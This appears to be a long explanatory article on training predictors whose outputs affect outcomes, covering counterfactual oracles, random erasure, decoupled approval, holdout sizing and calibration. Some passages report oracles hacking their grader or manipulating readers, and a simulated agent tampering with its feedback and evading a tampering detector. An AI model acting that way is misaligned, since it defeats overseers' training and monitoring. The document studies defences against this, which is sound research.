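*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) restated the design in standard machine learning terms. The learning is supervised, meaning that the system learns from labels produced independently of its output, and online, meaning that it continues after deployment. Erasure is just the random selection of live cases for training.

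Christiano had described much the same procedure under the name counterfactual oversight. In *human in the counterfactual loop*, a system that buys assets or operates heavy machinery consults a human before a randomly chosen fraction of its decisions, perhaps 0.001%. Whether or not it consults the human, it acts on its prediction of what the human would say if consulted. One person could then oversee thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day. The chance of consultation can't fall to zero, because the predictor needs some examples and the human needs practice. Those examples are clean labels only if the human judges each case without seeing the prediction or its consequences.

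### Why the draw comes last

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay by Christiano, specifies that the draw comes after the system decides. Suppose the newspaper instead erased the answers to even-numbered questions, and the question number was part of the oracle's input. Every training label would come from an even-numbered question, and people would read only the odd-numbered answers. A simple model would probably ignore the number, but a more capable one could answer the two kinds of question differently, and no score would reveal it. Dane County withheld scores in odd-numbered cases, which was good enough for a trial with judges but would be a poor choice here.

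A draw made in advance would also work if it stayed secret, but a flag in the input or a habit of erasing on quiet news days could reveal it. Drawing after the output is fixed prevents these leaks, provided the system can't predict the random number generator. Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic generator, but using one would be an easy precaution with a very capable system.

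The draw must also be independent of the answer. If an editor can stop a dramatic forecast from being erased, dramatic forecasts will seldom be scored. When the score is a penalty for error, this gives them an advantage over other forecasts.

If the draw is independent and unpredictable, the scored answers are a random sample of all answers. Harmful answers, such as attempts to manipulate the reader, are then on average as common among scored answers as among all answers. Suppose a program checks 1,000 scored answers and finds no harmful ones. The operators can then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all answers are harmful, assuming that the program recognizes harmful answers and the system hasn't changed in the meantime. The check would probably miss harmful answers that occur only once in 100,000.

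Christiano concludes that a system that behaves well on its training data must also behave well in use. That holds for the answers themselves, but people's reactions to a published answer can still make it inaccurate.

### Four oracles in a simulation

Armstrong later compared four kinds of oracle on an artificial problem. Each outputs a number between −5 and 5, and the outcome depends partly on that number. Two predictions equal the average outcome they cause. One is −2, with an expected squared error of 1, and the other is 4, with an error of 16 because outcomes there are much noisier. The lowest legitimate error is 0.25, at −2.5, where the prediction misses by half a point but the outcome has no noise. Predictions in a tiny range around 2.5 have zero error, and they represent answers that hack the system or trick its users.

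| Oracle | Method | Prediction it settled on | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded | Average all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | Try the 11 whole numbers, keep the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | Try 101 values, keep the best | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Average the outcomes of erased predictions | 1 | 1 if erased, 2 if read |

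The deluded oracle is an example of naive retraining. Its predictions never settled at −2, because near that point a small error in the prediction causes a larger error in the outcome. Its error was lower while it was still learning than after it had converged. The high-bandwidth oracle got a perfect score by finding the hack. The low-bandwidth oracle missed it only because 2.5 isn't a whole number.

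The counterfactual oracle uses the same averaging method as the deluded one, but learns only from the tenth of rounds in which an erasure replaces its prediction with zero. The average outcome in those rounds is 1, which the oracle quickly learned to predict, and the remaining squared error is noise. When people read a prediction of 1, the average outcome rises to 2, so the error is larger. The hack doesn't help the oracle, because it works only if the number 2.5 is released.

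### Zero reward or no update

Armstrong and O'Rourke specify a reward of zero when people read the answer, but in both of Armstrong's simulations the counterfactual oracle learns nothing from those cases. The two approaches have the same effect on a model trained by gradient descent on its squared error, because a reward that is zero for every answer doesn't change the model, but other learning algorithms do learn from the zeros.

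Suppose an algorithm keeps the average reward for each forecast it has tried, where the reward is the negative squared error. If the event has a 0.3 probability when nobody reads the forecast, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.5 average −0.21 and −0.25 over the scored cases. If only 5% of forecasts go unread (ε = 0.05) and every read case counts as zero, the averages become −0.0105 and −0.0125. The better forecast still has the higher average, but the algorithm needs about four times as many questions to tell the two apart with the same confidence as it would if it averaged only the scored cases, because chance differences in how often each forecast is scored add noise.

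Small samples cause a worse problem. After ten tries, there is a 60% chance that a forecast has never been scored. If it hasn't been, its ten zeros look the same as ten perfect predictions, so the algorithm may rank it above a good forecast that has been scored. Skipping the update when there is no score avoids both problems and has no drawback.

### Starting with a trained oracle

An untrained oracle that learns only from erasures would give poor answers at first. At ε = 0.05, its first 1,000 questions yield about 50 labels, and people read the other 950 or so answers while it has barely started to learn. Some of those answers could be harmful by accident, even though nothing rewards the oracle for harm.

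Operators can avoid this by first training the oracle on old outcomes, provided those labels are clean too. They could also start with ε = 1, which is the same as running it silently, and lower ε once its answers are good enough to use. Erasures after launch then keep the oracle up to date. Christiano points out that a random sample of live cases also exposes accidental patterns in the original data that don't hold in use. But Dai warns that an oracle built with current methods might perform very badly, and possibly do harm, while still adjusting to a change in the world.

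### Who may see an answer before scoring

People may look at the question, and often have to in order to produce the label, but only the scoring program should have access to the answer until the label is final. Dai recommends keeping the answer in protected storage and scoring it with a simple measure of distance from the label.

A probability is easy to score, but text is harder. One entrant in the *Contest* thread proposed asking an oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum and using a machine-learning model to judge how closely they matched the real ones. The entrant acknowledged that the oracle might use its text to attack the judging model, in which case the operators would need a simpler measure.

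In a comment on Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that even a simple program runs on a physical computer, so the label and the loss aren't truly beyond the oracle's influence. He argued that making the grader hard to hack is the same problem as keeping the AI confined. Christiano replied that gradient descent doesn't optimize for hacking the grader, so the danger is that training produces a model with that aim anyway. Dai came to agree that secure storage alone isn't enough.

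### Decoupled approval

Decoupled approval, a related method, lets people use every output. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies AI agents that learn from a supervisor's approval and can tamper with the channel that delivers it. Ordinarily an agent learns from the rating of the action it takes, so an action that inflates its own rating becomes more likely. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy (its probabilities for each action). It carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other, called the query. The rating changes only the query's probability.

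Suppose the correct rating is 1 for useful work and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. If the agent is rated on the action it takes, tampering gets 10 and work gets 1. Now suppose the ratings are decoupled, so the agent asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, and it tampers with probability t. A query about work then gets 1 + 10t on average, and a query about tampering gets 10t. The average rating for work is always higher by 1, so the agent learns to work.

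The general proof uses the same cancellation. Let δ(k) be the true approval of query k, c the amount that tampering adds, and ∇log π(k) the change in the agent's parameters that makes k more likely. Since c doesn't depend on k, the average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)].

The last factor is always zero, so tampering has no effect on the average update.

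Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Blocks store its feedback, and the agent can push them to change the recorded value.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
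| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement over standard training came from using approval and ignoring later rewards, which gave the agent no reason to seek out chances to tamper. Decoupling then removed much of the remaining tampering. Penalizing the agent whenever a detector caught it tampering failed. The agent learned to evade the detector by moving the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered in 84% of episodes.

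The approval in these experiments came from a neural network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would find it harder to judge actions that nobody carried out. The proof also fails if an action can raise its own rating in particular, for example by persuading the supervisor that persuasion is good. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

For forecasts, decoupling removes the reward for influence but leaves the influence in the labels. Suppose the newspaper's model draws two forecasts for each bank, both close to 0.30. The newspaper prints one and scores the other against the result. The scored forecast can't have affected the result, so the model can't improve its score by making extreme forecasts. But depositors read the printed forecast, which raises the risk of a run to about 0.34, so that becomes the forecast that scores best. Over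 later rounds, the forecasts climb towards 0.5, as they did under naive retraining. Erasing some forecasts before anyone read them and training only on those banks would have kept the model at 0.30.

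## How many clean labels a small holdout yields

Suppose the newspaper produces 10,000 forecasts a year and withholds each one with probability ε = 0.01. It then gets about 100 clean labels a year. If half of the events happen, the standard error of a rate estimated from n labels is √(0.5 × 0.5/n), or 5 percentage points for 100 labels. Reducing it to 1 point takes 2,500 labels, which would take about 25 years to collect. With ε = 0.05, the newspaper gets about 500 labels a year, and the standard error is 2.2 points after one year and 1 point after five.

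These figures are for a single average. If the model has to distinguish ten kinds of bank, it gets only ten labels a year for each kind at ε = 0.01, and each estimate has a standard error of 16 points.

### Waiting for outcomes while the risk drifts

The newspaper can't use a label until the event resolves, and the risk may have changed by then. Suppose the true rate rises by 1 point a year and the newspaper averages its labels from the last T years. Those labels are T/2 years old on average, so the estimate is T/2 points too low. With 100 labels a year, its mean squared error (in squared percentage points) is

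25/T + (T/2)².

A longer period reduces the sampling variance, 25/T, but makes the estimate more outdated. The best compromise is about 3.7 years, which gives a typical error of 3.2 points. Averaging all 25 years would cut the standard error to 1 point, but the estimate would be 12.5 points too low. If each outcome also takes a year to resolve, every label is a year older and the last term becomes (T/2 + 1)².

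| ε | Labels per year | Standard error after one year | Years to reach 1 point without drift | Lowest error with drift | Lowest error with drift and a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 5.0 points | 25 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 0.05 | 500 | 2.2 points | 5 | 1.9 points | 2.5 points |

With both drift and delay, collecting five times as many labels reduces the error by only a third. If the newspaper knew the trend, it could correct for it, but drift is rarely that predictable.

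### The size that minimizes total cost

To balance the harm of withholding scores against the benefit of more labels, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost for a population of N patients as

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average harm to a patient in the holdout, for example the chance of pre-eclampsia when the doctor has no score. The function k₂(n) is the average harm to a patient whose doctor uses a score fitted to n clean labels. Both include all harm, whereas k₁ in the earlier theorems included only the harm that a perfect score would have prevented.

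Exactly one holdout size minimizes ℓ(n) under four conditions:

- Patients without a score get the same care however many of them there are, so k₁ doesn't depend on n.
- More labels always make the score more useful, so k₂(n) falls as n grows.
- Each additional label helps less than the one before.
- A score fitted to fewer than some number M of labels is worse than no score, and a score fitted to more than M is better.

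The proof looks at the slope of the total cost,

ℓ′(n) = k₁ − k₂(n) + k₂′(n)(N − n).

At n = 0 the slope is negative, because the score is worse than having no score and more labels improve it. At n = N the slope is positive, because nobody is left to benefit from a better score. The slope rises steadily between these points, so it crosses zero only once. The best size is always larger than M.

Real learning curves can violate the third condition. Some models temporarily get worse as they receive more data, which can give the total cost two local minima. When Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues simulated such a curve, a method that assumed a smooth decline chose a size between the two minima, far from the best size.

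A simple learning curve gives an exact answer. Let k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the cost with a perfectly fitted score and a determines how much a shortage of labels adds. Apart from a constant, the total cost is then

(k₁ − c)n + aN/n,

and setting its slope to zero gives

n = √(aN/(k₁ − c)).

The best holdout has about 4,470 patients when a = 100, N = 100,000 and k₁ − c = 0.5. Withholding their scores adds 2,236 units of loss, and the remaining error in the new score adds almost the same amount across all the other patients.

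The break-even size M is a/(k₁ − c), or 200 labels here, so the formula can also be written n = √(MN). As in the earlier theorems, n grows with the square root of N. With M = 200, the formula gives the following sizes.

| Population N | Best holdout | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,414 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 4,472 | 4.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 14,142 | 1.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 44,721 | 0.4% |

The share falls because the same labels improve the score for everyone who uses it. This puts small operators at a disadvantage. With these costs, an operator with 10,000 cases who withheld only 1% of predictions would get 100 labels, and a model trained on those alone would do more harm than having no model.

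Withholding too many predictions is safer than withholding too few. In the example with 100,000 patients, a holdout that is 4,000 too large raises the combined loss from withholding and error from about 4,400 to 5,300, while one that is 4,000 too small raises it to about 21,300. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore advise erring toward a larger holdout.

But a better model can need a larger holdout. In one of their simulations, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) had lower costs than logistic regression at every holdout size, but its best holdout size was larger. The best size depends on how much the model still gains from additional labels.

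### The estimate for pre-eclampsia

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues had no access to the data behind ASPRE, the pre-eclampsia score, so they simulated almost 59,000 pregnancies from published statistics. They assumed that only the 10% of women with the highest scores would get aspirin, and that it would reduce their risk of pre-eclampsia by 63%. They fitted scores to samples of different sizes and calculated how many cases would occur if each score were used.

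They used two methods to find the best holdout size for 400,000 pregnancies over five years. The parametric method assumes that the learning curve has the form k₂(n) = an^(−b) + c, fits it to 120 of these calculations and solves for the size that minimizes total cost. The emulation method fits a more flexible curve with an error band to the total cost, and uses it to decide which holdout size to try next. It makes fewer assumptions, but its estimates vary more when the parametric form is correct. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues provide software for both methods in *OptHoldoutSize*.

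| Version | Method | Best holdout | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 preprint | Parametric | 10,271 (90% interval 8,103–12,438) | 8,172 |
| Final paper | Parametric | 12,684 (90% interval 10,811–14,556) | 8,177 |
| Both | Emulation | 13,313 | 8,164 |

The final paper's abstract recommends around 10,000 women, while its main text recommends around 12,000. Each parametric estimate lies outside the other's 90% interval, so those intervals must leave out some of the uncertainty.

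The exact holdout size hardly matters. *ASPRE example*, the software's worked example, gives the fitted curve as k₂(n) = 0.347n^(−0.889) + 0.02025. Combining this with k₁ = 0.0235 gives the expected number of cases for other holdout sizes.

| Holdout | Share withheld | Expected cases in five years | Cases above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25% | 8,404 | 232 |
| 5,000 | 1.25% | 8,189 | 17 |
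| 10,271 | 2.6% | 8,172 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 5% | 8,187 | 15 |
| 40,000 | 10% | 8,243 | 71 |

Halving or doubling the holdout adds fewer than 20 cases in five years. The hospital could choose a holdout of 5,000 for ethical reasons with very little harm to the population as a whole.

The estimate is more sensitive to k₁, the risk without a score, which has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. On the same curve, the best holdout would be about 8,300 if k₁ were one standard error higher and about 14,600 if it were one standard error lower. If k₁ were two standard errors lower, even a perfectly fitted score would prevent hardly any cases. Finding out how much ASPRE improves on ordinary care is therefore more important than refining the holdout size.

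The learning curve is also probably optimistic. The simulated outcomes follow a formula that logistic regression can nearly reproduce, and the outcomes of real pregnancies may be harder to fit.

### Making scarce labels go further

So far, each new version has learned only from the latest holdout. A language-model forecaster would need too many labels to start that way. At 100 labels a year, it would take more than 500 years to collect as many training questions as *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used, roughly 52,000. Like the oracle, the newspaper's model would have to train first on older clean outcomes and use the new labels for updates.

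Training on outcomes improves these models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of a language model with rewards based on several scoring rules. On 965 test questions, every trained copy had a better Brier score and better calibration than the original.

Older clean labels are still useful if the newspaper weights them correctly. Suppose the old estimate is typically off by 5 points because of drift, and 100 new labels give an estimate with a standard error of 5 points. Averaging the two reduces the typical error to 3.5 points. With 500 new labels, the old estimate should get only a sixth of the weight, and including it reduces the error from 2.2 points to 2.0. As Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out, even someone who knew the old risk exactly wouldn't know how far it had drifted.

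General-purpose pretraining seems to be a weaker substitute. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) tested three models pretrained on simulated tables. In most scenarios, their predicted risks were about as close to the true risks as those from a carefully fitted logistic regression. In the main simulation, they were clearly better only with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%.

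**Fitting a small correction.** Instead of retraining the whole model, operators can keep it and adjust its output. Platt scaling replaces each forecast p with a corrected forecast p′, using

logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Changing b moves all the forecasts up or down, and changing a makes them more or less extreme. The clean labels only have to determine these two numbers.

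Ebrahim's results suggest that 500 labels are enough to correct an existing model but 100 often are not. The newspaper would collect 500 a year at ε = 0.05 and 100 at ε = 0.01. In one test on stroke patients, 80% died or were left dependent in one population and 55% in the other. Models built on one population and applied to the other missed by 20 to 22 points on average, and a correction fitted to 500 local patients reduced that to between 1.4 and 2.3 points. In a simulation where the populations did not differ, a correction fitted to 100 patients raised one model's error from 1.5 points to 3.5. Even a correction fitted to 500 increased the error when the original model was built on 3,000 patients from the same population. Operators should therefore correct a model only when they expect the drift to be larger than the noise in the new labels.

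Language models show a similar pattern. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three models already trained on the task by only 0.001 to 0.007. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that corrections fitted to 1,000 labels often reduced calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03. But most of these methods also moved the outputs so close to the average rate that the models gave nearly the same probability for every case. Temperature scaling, which adjusts only a, avoided this.

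Borrowing a correction from another model saves labels but can make forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a test of a fixed correction, a = √3, taken from earlier work because language models tend to hedge towards 50%. The correction made the Brier score 1.7% worse.

Suppose 2,000 of the newspaper's 10,000 forecasts are especially important to readers, and withholding one of these does 16 times as much harm as withholding an ordinary one. If outcomes are equally uncertain in both groups, the most efficient withholding probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the harm. The newspaper could then withhold 2.5% of ordinary forecasts and 0.625% of important ones, and do the same total harm as it would by withholding 1% of all forecasts.

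This yields about 212 labels instead of 100. With appropriate weights, the standard error of the overall rate falls from 5 percentage points to 4. But the important forecasts supply 12 or 13 labels instead of 20, so the standard error for that group rises from 11 points to 14.

**Pooling related questions.** If 100 labels come from nine kinds of question, fitting a separate correction to each kind leaves about 11 labels per correction. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a compromise for a benchmark with nine sources of questions. All nine share the same a and b, and each source s also gets its own offset, δₛ:

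logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b + δₛ.

The fitting procedure adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared offsets, so a source needs many labels to move far from the shared correction. The offsets were useful because the model was overconfident on questions from Polymarket but underconfident on questions from an economic database. Pooling works less well if the questions depend on the same event, because their labels then contain less independent information than the same number of labels from unrelated questions.

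### Why rare, serious events gain least

For rare events, most labels record that nothing happened. To estimate a rate p with a standard error of one tenth of p, operators need about 100(1 − p)/p labels.

| Event rate | Expected events in 100 labels | Labels needed | Years at ε = 0.01 | Years at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3% | 3 | 3,200 | 32 | 6.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

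A model that estimates individual risks should get the average risk nearly right, and its risks should be neither too extreme nor too modest overall. Ebrahim checked how often a sample of 3,000 patients produced a model that met both conditions. Logistic regression and two of the pretrained models met them in 63% to 83% of samples at event rates of 10% and 30%, but in only 35% to 50% at a rate of 3%. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) points out that the usual rules for choosing a sample size aim for good performance on average across many possible samples. A hospital has only one holdout to train on, so its model may perform worse than that average.

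Even a large number of cases can contain little information. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) tested models on 30,720 cases over 64 days in five regions. Only five price spikes began in that time, on three days. Spikes were also rarer than in the data used to develop the models, with one following within 24 hours in 1.56% of cases, compared with 14% before. Every model, including the market operator's forecasts, had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 1.56% would have, though nobody could have known that figure in advance.

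The methods for saving labels also help least here. Unequal withholding leaves fewer clean labels for the forecasts that are most harmful to withhold. Pooling bases the correction for rare events mostly on common ones, but a model may be underconfident about ordinary bank failures and overconfident about a collapse of the whole banking system. If the newspaper published 20 forecasts a year about such a collapse and withheld 1% of them, it would get one clean label every five years. If each forecast had a 2% chance of coming true, a collapse would appear among those labels about once in 250 years.

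## Learning from outcomes that the prediction did affect

If the newspaper withholds 5% of its 10,000 forecasts a year, it gets 500 clean labels and discards 9,500 exposed ones. The exposed labels are a poor guide to the risk when nobody reads the forecast, but unlike clean labels, they show what happens after people read it.

### Which risk the reader needs

A model fitted to clean labels estimates f, the probability of the outcome when nobody sees the prediction. Once people see the prediction and respond to it, the probability is g. The newspaper's forecast of 0.30 is correct if nobody reads it, but printing it raises the probability to 0.34, so the published forecast is 4 points too low. The hospital's score of 0.50 becomes 20 points too high when doctors act on it and lower the patient's risk to 0.30.

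The hospital shouldn't lower its score to match because, as in the aspirin example, a lower score could lead doctors to stop a treatment that was working.

Whether a bank forecast should estimate f or g depends on who reads it. A regulator who receives the forecast privately needs f for the same reason the doctor does, to know what will happen without intervention. A single depositor can't stop a run and wants to know g, how likely a run is now that everybody has seen the newspaper. A public forecast should therefore match the outcome that follows its own publication.

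A forecast can do harm even when it matches the outcome it influences. Suppose 300 in every thousand banks suffer runs if a newspaper prints no forecast, 340 if it prints a run probability of 0.30, and 500 if it prints 0.50. Only the 0.50 forecast comes true, but printing it causes 200 more runs than printing nothing, so the newspaper can't decide based on accuracy alone whether to publish.

### Making the logged prediction an input

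To learn from exposed outcomes, a developer can treat the released prediction as one more input. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, set out to estimate

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for a case with characteristics x if the operators set its prediction to ŷ. The developer fits an ordinary model to logged triples of case, prediction and outcome. To find out what a new predictor would do, the developer puts its predictions into the fitted model before releasing any of them.

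A model that leaves out the logged predictions can't do this. The newspaper's response has a slope of 0.8, so if a new version raises every forecast by 10 points, the outcomes rise by 8 points, and a model of x alone predicts none of that rise.

But adding the extra input doesn't always help. Suppose the newspaper has printed 0.30 for every bank of a certain kind, and 34% of them suffered runs. The true response, 0.1 + 0.8p, fits this record, but so do a constant 0.34, which would mean that forecasts have no effect, and 0.64 − p, which would mean that they prevent runs. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove more generally that if the deployed predictor always gives the same prediction for the same case, M can't be identified from its log without further assumptions.

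Randomized predictions remove the ambiguity. Suppose the newspaper prints 0.25 for half of these banks, chosen at random, and 0.35 for the other half. Runs follow at 30% of the first group and 38% of the second. The run rate therefore rises with the printed forecast at a slope of 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. Extending this line gives a self-consistent forecast of 0.50, where the printed probability equals the run rate.

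That last step assumes that the response is a straight line. Randomization by itself identifies outcomes only for predictions that had some chance of release, and the newspaper has never printed 0.50. An ordinary holdout is similarly limited, because it compares releasing the current forecast with withholding it. This gives f and the read risk at the current forecast, but not the read risk at other forecasts.

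The estimate is also noisy. With 1,000 banks in each half, the slope has a standard error of about 0.21. The self-consistent forecast would be 0.40 if the true slope were one standard error lower, and there would be none between 0 and 1 if it were one standard error higher. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that even a little randomness in the predictions was enough in their simulations, but they had 200,000 records.

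Randomizing also means publishing figures the newspaper knows to be slightly off. For a lender it would mean setting applicants' interest rates partly by lottery, which the paper says regulation currently prevents. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore look for sources of variation that already exist:

- **Complicated predictors.** Suppose risk rises in a straight line with income and with the prediction, but the predictor's formula also contains income squared. Any curve in the outcomes must then come from the prediction.
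- **Cutoffs.** If a hospital flags everyone above a certain score, patients just above and just below it are nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff shows the effect of the flag.

Both methods assume that the effects of the case and the prediction add together. Without that assumption, a cutoff shows the effect only for patients near it. The first method also fails if income has a curved effect of its own, since nothing in the log would separate the two curves.

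Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on census income data with simulated influence. When the predictions came from a simple deterministic model, including them as an input gave worse results than leaving them out, because the fitted model attributed the entire outcome to the prediction. When the predictions included random noise, came from a more complicated model or were rounded, the same method did as well as a model trained on data from the new predictor's deployment. The simulated influence followed the assumed formula, so the experiment confirms the theory but doesn't show how often real responses are this simple. The researchers recommend changing a deployed predictor in small steps, because errors grow as the new predictions move away from the old ones.

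### Treating a release as an intervention

LawZero's design builds the same idea into the predictor. Bengio and colleagues require it to answer questions of the form "how likely is y, given x, if the operators release q?" Here the operators choose q themselves, so it is no evidence about the past and can change only what happens next. By contrast, someone who learned only that the newspaper printed 0.90 would suspect that its model had seen bad news about the bank. During training, no learning signal flows back through a released prediction, so the predictor is supposed to learn what a release would do without being rewarded for those effects.

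The program around the predictor then looks for a value that remains correct after its own release:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

For the newspaper, 0.30 fails the condition because the predictor expects a risk of 0.34 after publication, and 0.50 passes. LawZero applies this condition only when the program selects what to release, not to the predictor's training target, which stays unique whatever the response.

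More than one forecast may be self-consistent. In the bank-run example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all are, so each is an honest answer. Bengio and colleagues describe a random walk in which any released probability of a step to the right, from 1/4 to 3/4, becomes the true probability, so every value in that range is self-consistent. They want the program to choose by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest estimated risk of harm, which would select 0.1 for the bank. The choice still influences the outcome, but people can read the rule and object to it, which they couldn't do if training had settled the choice.

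Sometimes no score matches the event rate that results from releasing it. Suppose doctors treat only patients scoring above 0.3, and the event rate is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Any score up to 0.3 is then lower than the resulting event rate, and any score above 0.3 is higher. Bengio and colleagues suggest releasing the value that comes closest to satisfying the condition. That value is 0.30, which misses by 20 percentage points and leaves everyone untreated. A score of 0.31 misses by 21 points but gets everyone treated, with a fifth as many events. Choosing by the size of the miss alone would be a bad rule for this hospital, so the criteria need to include harm even when no consistent answer exists.

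Predicting the effect of a release also requires knowledge of how people respond to it, which calling the release an intervention doesn't supply. If the newspaper's past forecasts were deterministic, its log is consistent with many different responses. LawZero assumes that the same causal mechanisms govern past and future events, so its predictor might learn from comparable cases, such as depositors' reactions to credit-rating downgrades. How well that would work for a new kind of forecast is an open question.

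### Two retrainings instead of a holdout

Retraining changes the forecast, and this provides another source of variation. Hardt shows that if the outcome equals a fixed part s plus β times the released forecast, three successive forecasts from naive retraining reveal both numbers:

β = (p₂ − p₁)/(p₁ − p₀)  and  s = p₁ − βp₀.

The calculation requires no holdout, and it can be done before the retraining settles. It also works separately for each kind of case whose forecast has changed.

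| | Hospital | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Successive forecasts | 0.50, 0.30, 0.38 | 0.30, 0.34, 0.372 |
| Feedback strength β | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fixed part s | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Self-consistent forecast, s/(1 − β) | 0.357 | 0.50 |
| True unread risk f | 0.50 | 0.30 |

For the hospital, the method recovers the untreated risk exactly. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, however, argue that outcomes under a score can't identify f. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, likewise call the outcome without a score a counterfactual that nobody can observe once everyone has the score. The conclusions differ because Hardt's two-step result requires a linear response that stays the same through both retrainings, while Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume almost nothing about the shape of the response and expect the true risk to drift.

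Even then, s, the risk when the operators release a forecast of zero, can differ from f, the risk when they release no forecast. In the hospital, s and f are equal because patients go untreated whether their score is zero or they have no score. The newspaper's readers find a forecast of zero reassuring, which lowers the risk to 0.10, compared with 0.30 when they see no forecast. The newspaper can't learn the 0.30 figure from exposed outcomes, but withholding a few hundred forecasts would give a fair estimate of it.

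The estimate of the fixed part also depends on the assumed shape of the response. Hardt extends the method to responses that are linear in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The hospital's three forecasts fit that version perfectly too, but the fixed part then corresponds to a risk of 0.30 instead of 0.50, because zero on the log-odds scale means a score of 50%. Another retraining would hardly help to choose between the two versions, since they predict nearly the same next score, 0.348 and 0.345.

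Drift distorts these estimates the most. Suppose the newspaper's fixed part rises from 0.10 to 0.12 between the two retrainings. The third forecast is then 0.392, and the formulas give β = 1.3 and s = −0.05, which is impossible for a risk. Hardt acknowledges that the method fails when the signal or the feedback changes over time, but such changes are the usual reason to retrain. Randomizing within a single period is safer, because drift affects both groups alike. Even without drift, the estimate of β would be imprecise, with a standard error of roughly 0.5 for 1,000 banks per round.

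The method also harms patients. While the hospital uses the score of 0.30, it has 80 more events per thousand patients than it would with the correct score. Keeping the correct score but withholding it from 5% of patients would cause 10 more. The hospital could change the score by less, but the estimate would then be noisier.

### Testing whether predictions have any effect

Operators could skip these measures if they showed that their predictions don't affect outcomes, because every label would then be free of the predictor's influence. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that operators can run before they deploy a model. They give each case a yes or no prediction by coin flip, wait for the outcomes and compare the two groups with a chi-squared test. The coin flip is essential because a real predictor gives "yes" to cases that already differ from the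 rest, so their outcomes would differ even if nobody read the predictions.

If the outcome rates in the two groups are α₀ and α₁, the paper estimates the minimum number of cases per group as

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

where 3.841 is the value the chi-squared statistic must exceed for significance at the 5% level. For rates of 30% and 35%, the sum is 0.65 and the difference 0.05, so

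N = 3.841 × 0.8775/0.005 ≈ 674.

A sample of 674 cases per group is too small for a reliable test. The formula gives the sample size at which an observed difference equal to the true effect would just reach significance. Observed differences fall above and below the true effect about equally often, so the test would miss a true 5-point effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 1,380 cases per group, and a 90% chance takes about 1,840.

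The test needs far more data to detect small effects on rare outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl tried it on data from a Japanese fashion retailer that had placed recommended items at random positions on its pages. They treated the position (left or right) as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect in the full menswear data, but the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000, partly because so few recommendations led to a click.

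A result of "no effect" can also be wrong for reasons that a larger sample won't fix. The test compares one prediction with another, so it would miss an effect that any prediction has on its readers, such as depositors becoming nervous because their bank was mentioned. It also relies on predictions affecting all kinds of case similarly, because opposite effects in two groups could cancel out. The random predictions used in the test could also do harm, for example by sending a patient who could recover to palliative care. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be wrong to deploy a model if a large enough test would be too costly or unethical and no other method can detect the influence.

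The newspaper could avoid printing random forecasts by comparing banks whose forecasts it withheld with banks whose forecasts it published. It would need about 2,100 banks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in risk from 30% to 34%. The withheld group alone would then provide about 2,100 clean labels, enough to estimate the unread risk to within about 1 point without the comparison.

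## Leakage through readers, colleagues and linked events

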